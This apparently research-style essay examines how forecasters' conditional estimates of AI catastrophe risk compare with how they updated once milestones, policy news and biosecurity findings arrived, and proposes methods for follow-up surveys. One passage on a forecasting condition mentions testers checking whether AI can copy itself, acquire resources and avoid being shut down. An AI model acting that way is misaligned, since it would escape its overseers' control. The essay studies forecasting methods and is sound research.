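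Values can also affect the probability itself. The skeptic whose own calculation came to about a hundredth of their official forecast said they had been "hedging up". They then lowered the forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%, still about 50 times the calculated figure. If they kept the extra as a safety margin because extinction would be so terrible, the forecast partly reflected their values, and anyone who weighed it against the harm of extinction would be counting that harm twice.

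This skeptic didn't mention the harm, however, when giving reasons. They said that 2100 is too far away to have any idea what will happen, that they disliked forecasting 0%, and that they probably shouldn't use so many significant digits. The first is a good reason for a higher probability. If there is a 5% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the risk would be 2% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.1%. The other two are about how to report a number. So this may be a case of ordinary uncertainty and rounding, and we could find out by asking for the person's best estimate and any margin they have added to it.

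### Temperament or standards of evidence

The case that values or temperament explain the disagreement starts with how little the groups converged after weeks of discussion, although each could state the other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues say that something other than reasoning and evidence may have shaped people's beliefs, and cite research on how people argue themselves into conclusions they already favor. They also noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and kept in close touch by email, so the skeptics may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experiences. When Wesley and Blake's call ended without agreement, the moderator thought they had come back to whether to expect things to go well or badly by default, which sounds a lot like optimism and pessimism.

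This evidence is weak. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are used to writing careful forecasts to a deadline. Temperament is also different from values. Mood may explain why a cheerful doctor and a gloomy one disagree about whether a patient will recover, but one of them will still be closer to the truth.

Different standards of evidence explain the answers better. Blake distrusted theories of AI catastrophe because earlier predictions of disaster had failed, including fears about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug, and concluded that the world is too complex for such theories to come true. Wesley agreed that the world is complex but asked why that should help humanity, when most of the ways it could change unpredictably would leave no humans alive. They disagreed about what to assume when an argument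 can't be checked. That would explain why skeptics respond to an AI that causes harm and mostly ignore expert agreement about a theory. It doesn't explain why they would also respond when superforecasters change their minds, which doesn't demonstrate anything, so trust in particular people must also play a part.

Different standards are therefore the more likely explanation for most of what remains, though temperament may influence which standards a person adopts. A difference in standards can be tested, unlike a difference in values. Rosenberg and colleagues want to study whether people who trust theoretical arguments with many steps also trust them in other debates, and whether those people forecast more or less accurately. Lower accuracy on questions that had already resolved would give the concerned group a reason to rely less on such arguments about AI, while higher accuracy would give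 the skeptics a reason to take them more seriously without waiting for a demonstration.

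## What forecasters did when conditions came true

A conditional forecast is also a commitment about what to believe if the condition comes true. When Ruth gave herself a 60% chance of being late if it snowed, she was saying that 60% ought to be her estimate if she woke up to snow. Some of the events that researchers asked about have since happened, so we can begin to compare what people said they would think with what they then thought.

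### The commitment and its limits

Under the standard rule, called conditionalization, someone who learns that C has happened, and nothing else relevant, should set their new probability for U equal to their old P(U|C). One argument for the rule is that a clever bettor could take money from anyone who planned to break it. Suppose Ruth thinks snow is 70% likely and gives herself a 60% chance of being late if it snows, but plans to lower that to 40% once she sees snow. Tonight she considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if she is late, with a refund if it doesn't snow. If it does snow, she will sell the ticket back for 40 cents and lose 20 cents. She also considers 14 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays 20 cents if it snows. If she buys both, she ends up 14 cents poorer whether or not it snows.

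The bettor has to know Ruth's plan in advance, so the argument only shows that she shouldn't plan to depart from her conditional forecast. She may still have good reason to depart from it on the day, because she may learn more than that it has snowed. For example, she might hear on the radio that the trains are running normally, and put her chance of being late at 30%. That fits her earlier 60% as long as her estimate would have been above 60% without the announcement. If she expected such an announcement on a third of snowy mornings, she should say 75% on the others, since a third of 30% plus two-thirds of 75% is 60%. We can test other people's explanations for departing from their conditional forecasts in the same way, by asking what their estimate would have been without the extra news.

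A single departure from a conditional forecast proves little about a forecaster, because it can nearly always be explained as a response to some piece of evidence. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) starts from an older result that, if there are finitely many possibilities, any change of mind can count as conditioning on evidence unless the person now believes something they had given no chance. The paper extends this result to a whole set of opinions that someone might come to hold. These can all count as responses to evidence only if they fit a general form of the reflection principle, which says roughly that today's estimate should be the average of the estimates you expect to hold later. A long series of departures in the same direction is therefore suspicious.

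### Supposing something and finding it out

People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked Princeton students to estimate the chance that Bill Clinton won or lost a particular swing state in 1992. Twenty students first watched the experimenter look up the result in another state, 20 only supposed that result, and 20 heard nothing about another state. The average estimate was 64% among students who learned the result, 53% among those who supposed it, and 51% among those who heard nothing. Only learning the result had a clear effect, and the students who learned it were also more accurate.

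Zhao and colleagues suggest that people can't fully imagine believing what they suppose. For example, they ask whether you could say now what else you would believe if lions turned up in your neighborhood. If this also applies to AI, the actual discovery of dangerous abilities might worry skeptics much more than their conditional forecasts suggest.

But the students had no stake in how Clinton did, and experts with a position to defend may react too little. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins summarizes Tetlock's long study of political forecasts. Experts in the study who were surprised by events changed their beliefs less than their own earlier answers required. Those who drew on many ideas ("foxes") moved 59% of the required distance, and those who relied on one big idea ("hedgehogs") moved 19%. So we can't assume that conditional forecasts about AI err in one particular direction.

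### Policy news in spring 2023

The 2023 study allowed an early comparison between how people said they would change their minds and how they did, because the news that spring resembled some of its conditions. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was the same with or without required testing. In the quick version of the question about Muehlhauser's policies, the median was only three points lower with the policies than without them. Yet three members of the group lowered their estimates that spring because of the response to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues say this seems inconsistent, and list it among the reasons to doubt that people will change their minds as they say they will.

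The three cases differ, though. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had shifted and most of the field's leading figures had signed a statement about the risk. That is a large drop given how little the group expected even an actual testing law to change the risk, although this participant may not have shared the group's median view. Another went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously than expected, about the change the group predicted for Muehlhauser's policies. The last went from 21% to 18%, mainly after thinking harder about regulation, which the original estimate had largely left out. Conditionalization is a rule for updating on new information, so it doesn't cover changes that come from noticing a gap in one's own reasoning.

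The concerned group also expected public worry to be a bad sign. Their median forecast would be 25% if at least 15% of Americans told Gallup in 2030 that AI was the country's most important problem, and 20.5% otherwise. But when public worry grew in 2023, it reassured some of them. Both reactions can be right, because that much worry in 2030 would probably mean that something had gone wrong, whereas in 2023 people had begun to worry before anything had.

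### Milestones that came early

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, ten years earlier than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected and five years earlier than experts had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated language models on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

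The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but they also expected fast change in areas where it didn't happen. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' forecast and 60 times the actual amount. A general expectation of rapid change would explain both their smaller errors on AI and their larger errors on these technologies.

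The institute found that correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others. This is weak evidence, because only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Forecasters may have differed too little in skill for a link to show up.

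We also can't tell whether anyone stuck to a conditional forecast about the Olympiad, because the organizers didn't ask what participants would think of the extinction risk if an AI won gold early. Another of the institute's projects, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), shows who changed their minds about AI in general. It is a three-year survey of the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, participants rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

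The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. On a scale of how much AI will matter, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The superforecasters in 2022 had underestimated AI more than the experts had, and the superforecasters on this panel moved further, as we would expect if they are responding to events. But someone can expect AI to matter more without expecting more harm.

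### A biological threshold already met

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

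| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards included measures to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these safeguards to cancel most of the added risk.

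Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who held the median views and learned only this should therefore have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters in general did not raise their estimates. After August 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about almost the same outcome, defined slightly more broadly to also count $1 trillion of damage. Their median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. They may not have been the same people as before, and some may not have heard about o3. Others may have assumed that safeguards would be in place, which would put their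 forecasts near the 0.4% in the table. The threshold may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothesis than it did once a model had passed the test and no epidemic had followed.

That later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, is the nearest thing to a proper follow-up. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for forecasts before the results of a laboratory trial were known, then went back to the same people three months later. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only internet access, and others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, which was not a significant difference.

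Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is roughly what their conditional forecasts implied, since the median risk was 0.3% when forecasters assumed a 5% success rate in such a trial and 1.3% when they assumed 50%. But we can't tell from group medians whether each person's new estimate matched their own conditional forecast. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and their estimates were much closer together the second time, so we can't separate the effect of the trial from the effect of seeing those answers.

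### The 2023 conditions in December 2026

Most of the conditions in the 2023 study run until 2030, but AI has already met one of them. That condition was that AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. Formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI, but the event fits the plain wording of the condition.

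The concerned group had given AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem and the skeptics 20%, so neither group can say they expected it. Both had also said that a solution would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The skeptics' median risk was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't. A skeptic whose estimate hasn't changed since August has therefore done what the group said it would do, and we can't hold that against them. On the evidential reading, the conditional forecast should already have included anything the solution implies about the pace of AI progress, so a skeptic who is now far more worried must have learned something else or failed to imagine how they would react to the news.

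The table compares this condition with six others.

| Condition | Concerned | Skeptics | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Met |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close, but depends on a contest in 2030 |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open; the export order of June 2026 doesn't count |
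| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Open; no known event of this size |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | Open; AI companies' revenue is growing fast |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | Open; no large effect of AI on growth so far |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | Depends on a survey in 2030 |

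Whether several of these conditions came true depends on their exact wording. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A government had intervened on a leading AI system, but the order didn't require any testing. Similarly, METR, the organization named in the condition about dangerous abilities, reported in May that Mythos could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. That result measures skill, but the condition requires testers to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in realistic settings.

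The forecasting condition has become more likely but hasn't been met. A model matched superforecasters on one benchmark in July, but the condition requires AI to beat the median forecast of a team of ten on 100 set questions. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that in such cases we keep both conditional forecasts and put the condition's new probability into the rule of total probability. If AI now has an 80% chance of winning that contest, and we treat each group's medians as one person's answers, the skeptics' estimate should rise from about 0.12% to 0.18%, and the concerned group's from about 22.7% to 25%.

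Jeffrey's rule also applies when a condition hasn't come true yet. Yael gave a 31.5% chance that testers would find dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. If we spread that chance evenly over the period and testers have found nothing by the end of 2026, the chance of a finding by the end of 2030 falls to about 18%, and Yael's estimate of the risk should fall from 22.9% to 21.4%. But AI has improved so quickly that Yael might reasonably think such a finding is more likely now than it seemed in 2023.

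So far, AI has reached capability milestones sooner than forecasters expected, and the large accidents they considered haven't occurred. Neither fact is strong evidence for either side, because the skeptics already expected AI to become very capable this century, and the concerned group thought a large accident by 2030 was only 17% likely.

### The latest forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The overall figures come from the institute's announcement of its automated forecasts.

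| Experts' forecasts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts also commit the experts to future estimates. If AI reaches the rapid scenario, the median expert should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 10%, twice today's figure, unless other news intervenes. The experts mostly said the risk would be higher because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

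The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's lower figure of 5% does not necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, because LEAP surveys a different group, which includes economists and industry leaders.

The institute's written summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, 70% compared with 62%, to a much smaller event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In the previous wave, both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming the panel did agree, superforecasters expected the agreement in 2047 and experts expected it in 2050.

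On these questions, superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group. That doesn't mean the groups now agree about catastrophe, because in 2022 they also had similar short-term expectations and still disagreed about extinction. We also can't tell whether the concerned group and the skeptics have changed their views as they predicted, because the institute hasn't published a second round of forecasts from the 22 people who made those predictions.

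### How to run a follow-up

To prepare for a follow-up, researchers should record each person's overall estimate, both conditional forecasts, and how they imagine the condition coming true before the event. If the condition comes true, the researchers should return to the same people within weeks, because other news could also change their estimates. They should ask for a new estimate before showing people their old answers, since people who see their earlier forecasts may just repeat them.

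The researchers can then show each person their old forecast and ask about any difference. The most useful question is what else the person has learned, followed by how likely they had thought that news was and what they would estimate without it. Ruth could answer that she had given the radio announcement a one-in-three chance, and would have said 75% if she hadn't heard it. Someone who can't imagine the extra news going the other way is probably making an excuse. Researchers should also ask whether the event was as serious as the person had imagined, and whether they changed their mind because they thought of something new.

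We can compare forecasters by the share of the promised change that each one made. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% promised to go to 1% and went to 0.3%. That is 22% of the promised change in percentage points, but almost half of it in log odds. Because the skeptics' estimates are so low, the result depends heavily on the scale, so the researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

One event isn't enough to show that forecasters resist evidence, however many of them respond to it. They all hear the same news, so a reassuring law could make a hundred of them update less than they had committed to. Over many unrelated events, other news should sometimes make them update more than they had committed to and sometimes less. If they keep updating less, they are probably resisting the evidence, as Tetlock's experts seem to have done.

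The wording of a question must also stay the same between rounds. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the institute had presented one question incorrectly. The question asked panelists to predict other panelists' views rather than to give their own probability. If a follow-up switched between the two, the answers could change even though no panelist had changed their mind. Timing also matters, because LEAP started in 2025 and is due to last three years. Unless the institute extends it, the panel will end before anyone knows which scenario for 2030 came true.

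Forecasters may need an incentive to update as they said they would. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets", in which each side agrees in advance how far an event should change its view, and that scorecards record who keeps to the agreement. The 22 participants of 2023 have in effect made such a bet about mathematics, and the institute could now check whether they keep to it by asking them for new estimates.
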